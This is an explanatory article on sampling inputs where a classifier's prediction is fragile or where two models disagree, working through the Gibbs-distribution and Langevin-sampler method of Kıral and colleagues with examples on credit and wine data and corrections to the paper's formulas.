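# Generating inputs where a prediction is fragile or where two models disagree

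## What are prediction-risky and model-contrastive inputs?

A classifier is a function, learned from labelled examples, that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to each input. A bank's classifier might use the figures on a loan application to label it "good risk" or "bad risk". People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of held-out examples (the test set) that it labels correctly. Accuracy is an average over the cases in the test set, and it doesn't show which inputs would get a different label after a small change or from another, equally accurate classifier.

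Kıral, Aydın and Birbil (2025), in *Guided Data Generation for Understanding Model Behavior*, call an input prediction-risky when a model's output for it is close to changing, and model-contrastive when two models give it different answers. One can look for such inputs by searching the space of possible inputs instead of waiting for cases to arrive. Long before these terms were introduced, researchers in experimental design and active learning used disputed inputs to decide which case to measure or label next.

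### From score to label

Most classifiers compute a score, then use a cutoff to turn it into a label. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine-learning library, a two-class model returns the positive label when its probability for that class exceeds 0.5 or, if it produces another kind of score, when that score exceeds 0. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. With two features, one can draw it as a line or curve.

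The cutoff is chosen separately from the model. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* gives the example of physicians looking for tumours, who would rather order needless tests than miss a cancer and so want a cutoff well below 0.5. An insurance example in the same guide arrives at a cutoff of about 0.02. Changing the cutoff moves the boundary without changing any score, so for that insurer a customer with a probability of 0.03 is a borderline case, while one with a probability of 0.5 is far from the boundary.

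Closeness to the cutoff also has to be measured with the number that decides the label. Some scikit-learn classifiers report both a raw score and a probability that a separate procedure estimates afterwards. scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* warns that the two can conflict, so an input may get the positive label even when its estimated probability is below 0.5.

### Three model families

Linear models, kernel machines and tree ensembles compute their scores in quite different ways. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant:

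$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, then applies the sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which maps any score to a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5. The decision boundary is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in higher dimensions.

A kernel machine compares the input with points from the training data. For the support vector machine (SVM), the best-known member of the family, the score is a weighted sum of similarities plus a constant:

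$$s(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b$$

Here $x_i$ is a training point, $y_i$ is its label (+1 or −1), $\alpha_i$ is a non-negative weight learned in training, and the kernel $K$ measures similarity. Most of the weights are zero, and the points with positive weights are called support vectors. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2)$, equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so each support vector affects only nearby inputs. The polynomial kernel, $(\gamma\, x \cdot x' + r)^d$, does not fall off with distance in this way. It is called the cubic kernel when $d = 3$.

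A decision tree tests one feature at a time against a threshold, and these tests cut the input space into boxes. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, write a tree as $f(x) = y_l$ whenever $x$ lies in box $l$: one constant per box. A tree ensemble combines many trees,

$$F(x) = \sum_m h_m(x)$$

where each $h_m$ is constant on its own boxes. Gradient-boosted trees, of which XGBoost is a popular implementation, feed this sum into the sigmoid to get a probability, as scikit-learn's *Ensembles* sets out. In the original random forest each tree cast one vote for a class, whereas scikit-learn averages the trees' class probabilities. Either way the combined score is again constant on boxes (smaller ones), so it stays put as the input moves within a box and jumps at the wall.

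### The definitions

An input is **prediction-risky** for a model if its score is close to the cutoff or, with several classes, if the class probabilities are nearly equal. "Nearly equal" could describe all the classes or only the top two. Kıral and colleagues search for inputs with high entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. With three classes, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 are an exact tie between the top two labels but have an entropy of only 0.69. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have an entropy of 1.09, although one label is clearly the most likely. A search for high entropy therefore favours inputs where all the labels have similar probabilities, and can miss many that lie on the boundary between two of them.

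Whether an input is risky depends on both the input and the model. Kıral and colleagues trained a random forest and a single decision tree to assign wines to one of three regions, then generated 50 artificial wines for which the forest's probabilities averaged 0.31, 0.40 and 0.29. The tree assigned all 50 to the second region with full certainty.

*Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (2025) uses "risky" in a different sense, to describe an image that a classifier gets wrong although people can see what it shows. The classifier's score for such an image may be far from any cutoff.

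An input is **model-contrastive** for two trained models if they give it different labels or, in regression, clearly different numbers. All such inputs together form the disagreement region. Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021), in *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, define it for a whole pool of models with similar performance:

$$D = \{x : f_i(x) \neq f_j(x) \text{ for some } f_i, f_j \text{ in the pool}\}$$

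$D$ is a region of the input space, possibly in several separate pieces, rather than a list of existing cases, so it can be large even when no existing case falls inside it.

Labels can only be the same or different, so Wei and colleagues compare scores instead. They look for the largest gap between the scores of a model and a trusted reference model, which they call the maximum deviation. They treat a large gap as a reason to look at the input where it occurs, not as a fault in itself, since one model may have picked up a useful pattern that the other lacks.

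An input is **parameter-sensitive** if its label changes when the model's parameters are slightly perturbed. *Robustness quantification* (2025) calls a prediction robust if every model in some neighbourhood of the original one predicts the same single class, so an exact tie, the extreme case of riskiness, is never robust. Away from ties, equally risky inputs can differ in parameter sensitivity, even for a linear model. For example, with two features, weights (1, 0) and constant 0, the inputs (3, 0) and (3, 100) both have a score of 3 and a probability of 0.95, and both lie 3 units from the boundary. If the second weight changes from 0 to −0.04, the score of (3, 0) is still 3, but that of (3, 100) drops to −1 and its label flips. The large second feature had no effect on the original score, but it multiplies any error in its weight.

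Kıral and colleagues found a similar separation in a small neural network they trained on the FICO dataset, which contains 10,459 applications for home-equity credit. The prediction-risky inputs they generated had few recent credit inquiries, while the parameter-sensitive ones covered a much wider range of inquiry counts. The distributions of two other features, the total number of credit accounts and the average age of the file, looked alike in both sets. Because this comparison uses density plots for a single network, it shows that the two sets can differ but provides little evidence of how often they do.

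### Two senses of "fragile"

A prediction can be fragile because its score is close to the cutoff or because a small change to the input would flip the label. The flip distance is the size of the smallest change that flips the label, under a stated measure of distance. The score is a very poor substitute for flip distance when comparing different models.

In a logistic model with a single feature and a cutoff of 0.5, an input with probability $p$ has the score $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The score changes by $w$ for each unit of the feature, so the flip distance is the absolute score divided by $|w|$.

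| Weight | Probability | Score | Flip distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 4.60 | 46 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.46 |

A prediction with probability 0.51 under the shallow model is almost as easy to flip as one with probability 0.99 under the steep model. The first takes a change of 0.40 in the input and the second 0.46, even though the first looks like a coin toss and the second looks nearly certain.

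Within one linear model the problem disappears, because every score is divided by the same constant and both measures therefore rank the inputs in the same order. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model margin-consistent when, of any two inputs, the one with the smaller gap between its two leading scores also has the smaller flip distance. They prove that a threshold on the score gap can pick out the inputs with a flip distance below any given value if and only if the model is margin-consistent. Nonlinear models are not guaranteed to have this property. In tests on image networks trained to resist small perturbations, they found rank correlations between the two measures of up to 0.86, with two networks well below the rest.

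A decision tree can have a decision boundary but no prediction-risky inputs. The depth-two tree in scikit-learn's guide to cutoffs may be an example, since it gives its first four inputs probabilities of either 0.06 or 0.96 for the positive class. If a region with probability 0.06 borders one with probability 0.96, an input very close to the border has a tiny flip distance but a score far from the cutoff.

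Both senses of fragility are somewhat related to error, but neither means that the prediction is wrong. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) measured flip distance for an image network as the largest change to any one input value, and found a median of 0.00089 for correctly classified images and 0.00017 for misclassified ones. Training the network to withstand perturbations raised these medians to 0.0033 and 0.0005, but did not make flip distance any better at separating errors from correct predictions. A flip distance therefore has to be compared with others from the same model.

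*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compares the confidence of decisions that stay the same when the input is rewritten with that of decisions that flip. On two of its tasks, confidence was 0.54 to 0.66 for decisions that flipped, 0.67 to 0.86 for stable but wrong decisions, and 0.76 to 0.90 for stable and correct ones. A score near the cutoff was a good warning that the decision might flip, but a much weaker warning that it was wrong.

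### Where two models disagree

If two classifiers disagree at some input and we gradually move the input until they agree, at least one model's label must change at the point where they start to agree. The edge of a disagreement region therefore always lies on the decision boundary of at least one of the models. Inputs inside the region need not be near either boundary.

Two logistic models with one feature make this concrete. Model A has the score $3(x-2)$ and its boundary at 2. Model B has the score $3(x-4)$ and its boundary at 4. Reading from left to right along the feature:

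| $x$ | 1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.998 | >0.999 |
| B's probability | <0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Labels (A, B) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The two models disagree for inputs between 2 and 4. At the midpoint, $x = 3$, model A gives the positive class a probability of 0.95 and model B gives it 0.05, so both are confident but predict different labels. At $x = 1.9$, model A is close to changing its label, but the models still agree. An input is both risky and contrastive only near the ends of the region, such as at 2.1 or 3.9, and each of these inputs is risky for just one of the two models. Someone who checks only one model's low-confidence predictions would find one end of the region but miss the other end and the middle, where the models disagree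 most.

For two trees, the disagreement region is a collection of non-overlapping boxes. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) proves this by overlaying the boxes of one tree on those of the other. Both outputs are constant within each overlap, so the trees either agree throughout it or disagree throughout it. Regression has no labels, so the argument about boundaries doesn't apply. There, the region's edge is where the gap between the two predictions passes the threshold chosen for "clearly different".

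### Why generate such inputs?

An ordinary test set often contains few inputs of either kind. The steep logistic model above predicts probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51 only within an interval of the feature 0.008 wide. If a thousand test cases were spread evenly over ten units of the feature, we would expect about one to fall in that interval. For the shallow model, the interval is 0.8 wide and would contain about eighty.

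Test sets can contain just as few inputs on which two models disagree. On the FICO data, Kıral and colleagues trained XGBoost and logistic regression to nearly the same accuracy, 71.8% and 70.5%, and the two models disagreed on 5.5% of the test cases. Because there are only two labels, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. These figures therefore imply that only XGBoost is right on 3.4% of the test set, only logistic regression is right on 2.1%, and both are wrong on about 26%. The usual comparison of accuracies would show only the 1.3-point gap. In a test set of 2,000 applications, the models would disagree on 110, which is not many for working out which combinations of 23 features set them apart. When Kıral and colleagues sampled inputs with a function that favours disagreement, the models disagreed on 90.1% of them. That figure measures how well the search found disagreements,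 not how often the models disagree on real applicants.

Disagreements are sometimes more common. Renard and colleagues found that classifiers within 5% of one another in performance disagreed on between 10.64% and 28.81% of validation cases, depending on the dataset. They counted a case if any model in the pool differed from the rest, so adding models can raise the share but never lower it. These figures therefore aren't comparable with the 5.5% for a single pair.

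Two models can disagree in regions that contain no test cases. Kıral and colleagues trained an RBF SVM and a cubic SVM on points arranged in two concentric rings, and the models disagreed in an area near the centre, where the dataset has no points. More data from the same two rings would leave that area empty, so the disagreement can only be found by searching the input space itself.

Researchers propose different uses for these inputs. Renard and colleagues want to help a practitioner choosing among similar models see which cases the choice will affect. The practitioner might then collect new labels for those cases or treat them with more care. Wei and colleagues suggest that a company about to replace a model that has worked for years could look for the inputs where the new version differs most from the old. Kıral and colleagues suggest checking whether disagreements fall mainly on a protected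 group. They also suggest using disagreements to guide data collection, since these may reveal parts of the input space that the available data cover poorly. They present these uses as possibilities and leave the full pipelines outside the scope of their paper.

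## How are such inputs generated by sampling?

To generate a population of inputs, Kıral and colleagues write a question about the model as a function of the input, turn that function into a probability distribution, and draw hundreds or thousands of inputs from it. The draws form an artificial dataset, whose features one can plot and compare with those of real cases. One could also find a prediction-risky input by adjusting any input until the model's probability reached 0.5, but each starting point would give only one such input.

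### From a question to a guidance function

The guidance function $G(x)$ assigns a number to every possible input, and the number is low where the behaviour of interest occurs. For a two-class model with probability $p(x)$, a simple choice for risky inputs is

$$G(x) = (2p(x) - 1)^2$$

which is 0 when $p = 0.5$ and 1 when the model is certain. With several classes, the negative of the entropy plays the same role.

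For model-contrastive inputs, Kıral and colleagues use a loss $\ell(f_1(x),\, 1 - f_2(x))$, which measures how far the first model's output is from the opposite of the second's. In regression they use $\exp(-(f_1(x) - f_2(x))^2)$, which equals 1 when the predictions coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. For two classifiers with probabilities $p$ and $q$ they use binary cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises in training:

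$$G(x) = -(1-q)\ln p - q \ln(1-p)$$

$G$ uses the probabilities rather than the labels because a function of the labels would be flat except at the boundaries, so it would give a search no direction to follow.

Cross-entropy has a side effect that appears with the two logistic models from the previous section (A has its boundary at 2, B at 4). The table uses $p$ from A and $q$ from B, and includes a symmetric alternative for comparison.

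| $x$ | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (A, B) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 2.43 | 3.62 |
| $1-(p-q)^2$ | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The models disagree at 3.9, but cross-entropy is much higher there than at 1.9, where they agree. At 3.9 model A is almost certain, while the target, which is one minus B's probability, is only 0.57, and cross-entropy heavily penalises near-certain predictions when the target is close to 0.5. Swapping the models moves the penalty to the other end of the disagreement region. A search with this $G$ will therefore find mostly inputs where the models disagree and both are confident, and will underrepresent those where they disagree but only one is confident.

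For parameter-sensitive inputs, Kıral and colleagues draw perturbed copies of the parameters from a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained values. $G$ should be low where the copies' predictions differ from the original's, so one can write it as minus the average loss between them:

$$G(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(f_{\theta_k}(x), f_\theta(x))$$

In a linear model, independent perturbations with standard deviation $s$ give the score a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{1+\lVert x\rVert^2}$. Sampling therefore favours inputs with large feature values, unless they lie so far from the boundary that the perturbations are unlikely to change the label.

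### From the guidance function to a distribution

Kıral and colleagues then ask for the distribution $P$ over inputs that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_P[G] - \tau H(P)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution, here a measure of how widely it spreads over the input space, and $\tau > 0$ is the temperature. Minimising the average of $G$ alone would put all the probability on the lowest point, and the entropy term pays for spreading out. The solution is the Gibbs distribution, with density

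$$\pi(x) \propto \exp(-G(x)/\tau)$$

The temperature controls how strongly sampling favors inputs with low $G$. For $G = (2p-1)^2$, the next table gives the ratio of the density at the cutoff to the density at an input where the model's probability is 0.6 or 0.9.

| Temperature | Relative to $p = 0.6$ | Relative to $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 55 | $6 \times 10^{27}$ |

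At a temperature of 1, the sampler gives almost the same weight to an input with an evenly split prediction as to one with a confident prediction. At 0.01, it stays very close to the boundary but moves less easily from one part of it to another.

These ratios compare densities, but the number of draws from a region also depends on its volume. If the region around $p = 0.9$ has 6,000 times the volume of the region around $p = 0.5$, then at a temperature of 0.1 the sampler will draw ten times as many inputs from the region around $p = 0.9$, despite its lower density. Differences in volume of this size are quite possible with 23 features, so one has to check the draws against the models, because a typical draw may not have the behaviour that $G$ describes.

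For linear regression, Kıral and colleagues derive the distribution exactly. They want inputs whose predicted value is a target $t$, and they average the squared miss over a range of plausible parameters instead of using only the trained ones. The parameters follow a Gibbs distribution of their own, built from the training loss at temperature $\tau$. The averaged guidance function is then, up to a constant,

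$$G(x) = (\hat y(x) - t)^2 + \tau\,(x - \bar x)^\top A^{-1} (x - \bar x)$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the trained model's prediction, $\bar x$ is the mean of the training inputs and $A$ is their covariance matrix. The second term grows as the input moves away from the training data, in units of the data's own spread. The generated inputs have the mean

$$\bar x + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat y)}{\tau + \mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}\,(t - \bar{\hat y})$$

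with $\bar{\hat y}$ the average prediction on the training data. Each feature shifts in proportion to how strongly it varies together with the prediction. If predictions have a variance of 1 and the target lies 2 above the average, then with $\tau = 0.1$ the generated inputs have an average prediction 1.82 above it, and with $\tau = 1$ only 1.0 above it. The pull towards the data comes entirely from the uncertainty about the parameters. A guidance function built on one fixed model has no such pull.

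### The anchor

To keep the generated inputs near a real case $x_0$, one adds a penalty:

$$G(x) + \lambda \lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2$$

This multiplies the density by a Gaussian centred on the anchor $x_0$, with variance $\tau/(2\lambda)$ in each feature. For $\tau = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, the standard deviation is 0.1. Raising the temperature $\tau$ to 1 without changing $\lambda$ increases the standard deviation to 0.32, so $\tau$ and $\lambda$ have to be chosen together.

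An anchor, or a fixed range for every feature, is also mathematically necessary. Take a logistic model with one unbounded feature. Far from the boundary, its probability approaches 0 or 1 and $G$ approaches 1, so at a temperature of 0.1 the density levels off at $e^{-10}$. This value is tiny, but the tail is infinitely long, so the density integrates to infinity. No probability distribution has this density, and a sampler run for long enough would drift away from the boundary permanently.

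### One step of the sampler

Nobody can draw directly from $\pi$ for a typical trained model, so Kıral and colleagues use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). It builds a chain of inputs, each made from the one before by a small move downhill on $G$ plus random noise:

$$x' = x - \eta \nabla G(x) + \sqrt{2\eta\tau}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\nabla G$ is the gradient (the direction of steepest increase) and $\varepsilon$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The new point is only a proposal. The algorithm accepts it with probability

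$$\alpha = \min\left\{1, \frac{\pi(x')\,q(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\,q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

and otherwise stays at $x$ for another step. The function $q(x' \mid x)$ is the density with which the sampler proposes $x'$ from $x$. *Metropolis-adjusted interacting particle sampling* (2023) gives its general form, which in the present notation becomes

$$q(x' \mid x) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x' - x + \eta \nabla G(x) \rVert^2}{4\eta\tau}\right)$$

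The unknown constant in $\pi$ cancels from the ratio $\pi(x')/\pi(x)$, and computing this ratio takes one more evaluation of the trained models. For the image-generating models in *Metropolis-Adjusted Diffusion Models* (2026), even the ratio cannot be computed.

As a worked example, take $G(x) = (2x-1)^2$, as if the model's probability were simply equal to its single feature, with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$. The chain is at $x = 1$, where $G = 1$ and the gradient $4(2x-1)$ is 4. Suppose the noise draw is 0.5. The proposal is

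$$x' = 1 - 0.05 \times 4 + \sqrt{0.01} \times 0.5 = 0.85$$

At 0.85, $G$ is 0.49 and the gradient is 2.8, so the density is higher by a factor of $e^{(1-0.49)/0.1} = e^{5.1}$, about 164. The forward move misses its expected landing point by 0.05, which gives $q(x' \mid x) \propto e^{-0.125}$. A move back from 0.85 to 1 would go uphill and miss by 0.29, which gives $q(x \mid x') \propto e^{-4.205}$. The ratio is $e^{5.1 - 4.205 + 0.125} = e^{1.02}$, or 2.77. Because this exceeds 1, the sampler accepts the proposal with probability 1. It would accept the opposite move, from 0.85 to 1, with probability 1/2.77 = 0.36.

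Without the acceptance test, the chain would still settle near 0.5, but with the wrong spread. The target distribution in this example has a standard deviation of 0.112, while a chain that accepts every proposal settles at 0.125, making the variance 25% too large. Halving the step size reduces the excess to 11%. This roughly matches a general result, cited in *Metropolis-adjusted interacting particle sampling*, that the bias grows linearly with the step size. The same paper gives a rule for problems with many features, which is to choose a step size at which the sampler accepts about 57.4% of its proposals. Much smaller steps are accepted more often but explore slowly, and much larger ones are mostly rejected.

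In their appendix, Kıral and colleagues print the proposal density with a different scaling, $\exp(-\lVert x' - x + \tau\nabla G(x)\rVert^2/(4\tau))$. This would be right for a step size of $\tau$ and a temperature of 1, but it doesn't match the proposal they define a few lines earlier. In the worked step, the printed density gives a ratio of 121, so the sampler still accepts. But it would accept the opposite move less than 1% of the time instead of 36%. The long-run result can be computed exactly for this $G$, and a chain using the printed density would behave as if the temperature were 0.057, with a standard deviation of 0.085. The version with $4\eta\tau$ is therefore the one to use when reimplementing the method.

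### Trees have no slope

Linear models with a sigmoid and kernel machines with an RBF kernel have smooth scores, so $\nabla G$ exists everywhere and usually gives a useful direction. A tree ensemble's score is constant on each of its boxes, so the gradient is zero inside every box and undefined at the boundaries. Without the downhill term, the proposal is just $x$ plus noise, which is a random walk.

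A random walk still samples the right distribution. It proposes a move from $x$ to $x'$ with the same probability as the reverse move, so the two $q$ terms cancel and the sampler accepts with probability $\min\{1, e^{-(G(x')-G(x))/\tau}\}$. But it is slow, because nothing directs the chain towards the wall where the label changes. With a noise of 0.1 per step, a chain in the middle of a box one unit wide needs about 25 steps on average to leave it along one feature.

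Kıral and colleagues propose to get a direction from a blurred version of $G$, its average over a Gaussian cloud of width $\sigma$ around the input:

$$G_s(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[G(x + \sigma\varepsilon)\right]$$

The average changes gradually as the cloud moves across a wall, so it has a slope even where $G$ itself is flat. The gradient needs no derivatives of the model:

$$\nabla G_s(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[G(x + \sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\right] \approx \frac{1}{\sigma J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} G(x + \sigma\varepsilon_j)\,\varepsilon_j$$

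The sampler evaluates $G$ at $J$ randomly shifted copies of the input and averages the shifts, weighting each by its value of $G$. It then moves opposite to this average, away from directions where $G$ is high.

For a single wall with $G = 1$ on the left and $G = 0$ on the right, the slope when $\sigma = 0.1$ is −4.0 at the wall, −2.4 at a distance of 0.1, and only −0.04 at a distance of 0.3. When $\sigma = 0.3$, the slope is −1.3 at the wall and still −0.8 at a distance of 0.3. A wider cloud lets the sampler respond to walls further away, but it also averages over narrow boxes that the sampler may be meant to find.

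The formula in the paper's appendix lacks the factor $1/\sigma$. Without it, the slope at the wall would be −0.4 for every $\sigma$, which is ten times too small when $\sigma = 0.1$. This error is fairly harmless. If the sampler uses the same shrunken gradient in the proposal and in $q$, the limit stays correct and the proposals are only less well directed.

The estimate is noisy. Deep inside a box where $G = 1$, the true slope is zero, but the average of ten random shifts is not. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the estimate there has a standard deviation of about 3.2, nearly as large as the true slope at a wall. Because each shift has an expected value of zero, subtracting $G(x)$ from every $G(x + \sigma\varepsilon_j)$ leaves the expected result unchanged, and it makes the estimate exactly zero whenever all the copies land in the same box as $x$.

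### Does the shortcut keep the limit exact?

The acceptance test needs the gradient at the new point as well as the old one, because $q(x \mid x')$ describes the move back. For a smoothed tree, this takes another $J$ evaluations per step. Kıral and colleagues avoid these evaluations by assuming that the gradient is the same at both points. They say that this is approximately true for step functions and small steps, and that the acceptance step makes the Gibbs distribution the limiting distribution whatever the proposal.

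The last claim is wrong. The acceptance test can correct any proposal, as *Non-Log-Concave and Nonsmooth Sampling via Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms* (2023) remarks, but the ratio must use the density of the proposal that the sampler actually used, in both directions. If the gradient is taken at the wrong point, $q(x \mid x')$ is the density of a different proposal.

In the worked example, if the sampler uses the gradient at the starting point for both directions, the ratio for the move from 1 to 0.85 falls from 2.77 to 0.41, and the ratio for the move from 0.85 to 1 is also 0.41. The test should favour the downhill move by 2.77 to 1, but it now favours neither direction. For this $G$ the same happens with every pair of points, so the test rejects proposals without correcting anything. The chain settles at a standard deviation of 0.125, the same as with no test.

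The size of the error will differ in the paper, because the example is smooth and the paper uses the shortcut for trees. The error shrinks as the steps get smaller relative to $\sigma$, because the smoothed gradient then hardly changes between the two points. A chain with an approximate acceptance ratio need not keep the intended distribution, and *Noisy Monte Carlo* (Alquier, Friel and colleagues, 2014) bounds how far off it can be. In the simplest case, the exact chain's distance from its limit shrinks by a factor $\rho$ at every step, and the error in the ratio is at most $\delta$. The approximate chain then ends up within $\delta/(1-\rho)$ of the target. With $\rho = 0.99$, which is quick convergence for a hard problem, an error of 0.001 in the ratio could become an error of 0.1 in the distribution.

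Approximate tests can still do well in practice. *Austerity in MCMC Land* (2013) describes a Langevin sampler without an acceptance test that steep gradients occasionally threw far off course. Adding an approximate test made its output almost indistinguishable from the target distribution. The problem had only one parameter and a known answer, so one could see the agreement.

An exact version for trees isn't difficult. At each step the sampler draws the shifts $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_J$ once and uses them to estimate the gradient at both $x$ and $x'$. For any given set of shifts, the proposal has a known density, so the test is exact. A test that is exact for each component of a random mixture of proposals is also exact for the mixture. *Austerity in MCMC Land* uses the same principle for gradients estimated from random batches of data. The remaining noise in the gradient only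 slows the sampler, though it can slow it a lot. In the high-dimensional analysis of *Particle Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithms* (2014), gradient errors that are too large force the sampler to take smaller steps, until it does no better than a random walk.

### Credit applications: XGBoost against logistic regression

The main test with a tree ensemble compares XGBoost and logistic regression on the FICO credit data, where the two models disagree on 5.5% of the test applicants. Kıral and colleagues used the cross-entropy function above as $G$, set the temperature to 0.1, and ran four chains of 20,000 steps each. They discarded the early part of each chain and kept every tenth point of the rest, which left 6,000 artificial applicants. The models disagreed on 90.1% of them. The share is below 100% because, at a positive temperature, inputs where both models predict probabilities close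 to the cutoff still have some chance of being sampled, whether or not the labels match. $G$ is 0.71 when both models predict 0.45 and 0.69 when one predicts 0.55 and the other 0.45, so it barely distinguishes agreement from disagreement near the cutoff.

The next step is to plot the features of the generated cases and see where they differ from the real ones, as Kıral and colleagues also do for two regression models of house prices. A difference can come from the models, but it can also come from the sampling, because $G$ doesn't account for how common an applicant is. If neither model uses a feature, and nearly all real applicants have a value close to zero for it, the sampler will still spread that feature over its whole permitted range, and the plot will show a large shift unrelated to the disagreement. A fairer baseline would be a second run with the same ranges and a constant $G$, since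 any difference between the two runs is due to the models.

This matters more because of how the sampler keeps features in range. Kıral and colleagues scale each feature to lie between 0 and 1, then let the chain move in an unbounded variable $z$ with $x = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. No feature can leave its range, but the density in $z$ has the same defect as the unbounded logistic model. As $z$ grows, $x$ approaches 1 and $G$ levels off, so the density never falls to zero. In terms of $x$, the mapping multiplies the density by $1/(x(1-x))$ for every feature, which concentrates probability near the smallest and largest values. Multiplying the density in $z$ by $x(1-x)$ for every feature cancels this exactly. Without that correction or an anchor on $z$, the chain has no limiting distribution, and the generated applicants drift towards extreme values the longer it runs.

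### Risky applicants for a neural network

For their small neural network, Kıral and colleagues generated 500 prediction-risky applicants. The average probability of the "bad" class was 0.525, with a standard deviation of 0.017.

All the draws are borderline, but they aren't centred on the cutoff. If they roughly follow a bell curve, about 93% of them lie on the "bad" side. This may be because the network assigns a probability just above 0.5 to more of the input space than just below. It may also be because the chains approached the boundary from one side and had not yet spread across it.

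The same doubt applies to the applicants' features. The generated applicants cluster around 400 months (33 years) since their oldest credit account was opened, while real applicants cover a much wider range. The generated applicants also show a stronger peak at zero for seriously late payments. Kıral and colleagues conclude that the network's predictions are ambiguous for applicants with long credit histories and for those with few or no past delinquencies. However, the boundary of a network with 23 inputs is a surface with 22 dimensions, so a change in some other feature could probably offset a shorter history. This sample is narrow in most features, which may show where borderline applicants concentrate or only how far the chains moved.

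For the same network, the parameter-sensitive applicants had a wider range of recent credit inquiries than the risky ones, and also differed from them in the time since the most recent account was opened. Kıral and colleagues suggest that frequent inquiries go with varied financial behaviour. If so, the network may be less stable for such applicants, though the plots alone can't confirm that explanation.

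One can also use the generated inputs to form hypotheses and test these on real cases. Kıral and colleagues did this for the image classifier ResNet-50. They sampled in the latent space of an image generator to produce images that ResNet-50 labelled "goldfish", and noticed that all of them contained orange. When they turned 50 real photographs of goldfish grey, the number that the network labelled correctly fell from 48 to 34. For snails, the same change reduced the number only from 45 to 44. A similar test for the credit model would be to take real applicants with short histories, lengthen the histories to 400 months, and see whether the applicants' probabilities move towards 0.5.

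### Wines that confuse a forest

The wine data contain 178 wines from three Italian regions, each with 13 chemical measurements. For 50 artificial wines, the random forest's prediction was uncertain while the single tree predicted region 2 with certainty. These wines have an unusual mix of measurements, and the table gives means and standard deviations for seven of them.

| Measurement | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Generated |
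|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proline | 1116 ± 222 | 520 ± 156 | 630 ± 114 | 1201 ± 233 |
| OD280/OD315 (a light-absorption ratio) | 3.16 ± 0.36 | 2.78 ± 0.49 | 1.68 ± 0.27 | 1.69 ± 0.39 |
| Colour intensity | 5.53 ± 1.23 | 3.09 ± 0.92 | 7.40 ± 2.30 | 2.34 ± 0.60 |
| Hue | 1.06 ± 0.12 | 1.06 ± 0.20 | 0.68 ± 0.11 | 1.27 ± 0.14 |
| Proanthocyanins | 1.90 ± 0.40 | 1.63 ± 0.60 | 1.15 ± 0.40 | 2.46 ± 0.41 |
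| Ash | 2.46 ± 0.22 | 2.45 ± 0.31 | 2.44 ± 0.18 | 1.83 ± 0.25 |
| Magnesium | 106 ± 10 | 95 ± 17 | 99 ± 11 | 99 ± 29 |

The generated wines have the high proline of region 1, the pale colour of region 2 and the low absorption ratio of region 3. The trees in a forest test different measurements, so some probably classify these wines by proline, some by colour and some by absorption ratio, which makes the average even. A single tree reaches its answer after a few tests, and if it tests colour first, it may never test the measurements that point to the other regions. Its high confidence is little evidence that the answer is right, because a tree grown until each box contains only one class assigns full probability to one class for every input.

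Ash is hard to explain this way. It is almost the same in all three regions, but in the generated wines it is about three standard deviations below the mean of region 1. For 6 of the 13 measurements, the generated mean lies outside the range of the three regional means. Magnesium has the right mean but about twice the usual spread, as expected for a measurement that the forest hardly uses. The table therefore reflects both the forest and a sampler that isn't constrained to stay near real wines.

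### Reading the diagnostics

Successive points in a chain resemble one another, and the chain can miss parts of the distribution. Kıral and colleagues report three standard checks.

The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would give the same precision as the correlated ones. For the 6,000 applicants sampled to make XGBoost and logistic regression disagree, it is about 3,780. This is ample for estimating an average such as the 90.1% figure, which has a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. The calculation assumes that the chains have explored the whole distribution. If a chain stays in one region, its effective sample size only measures how well it has sampled that region.

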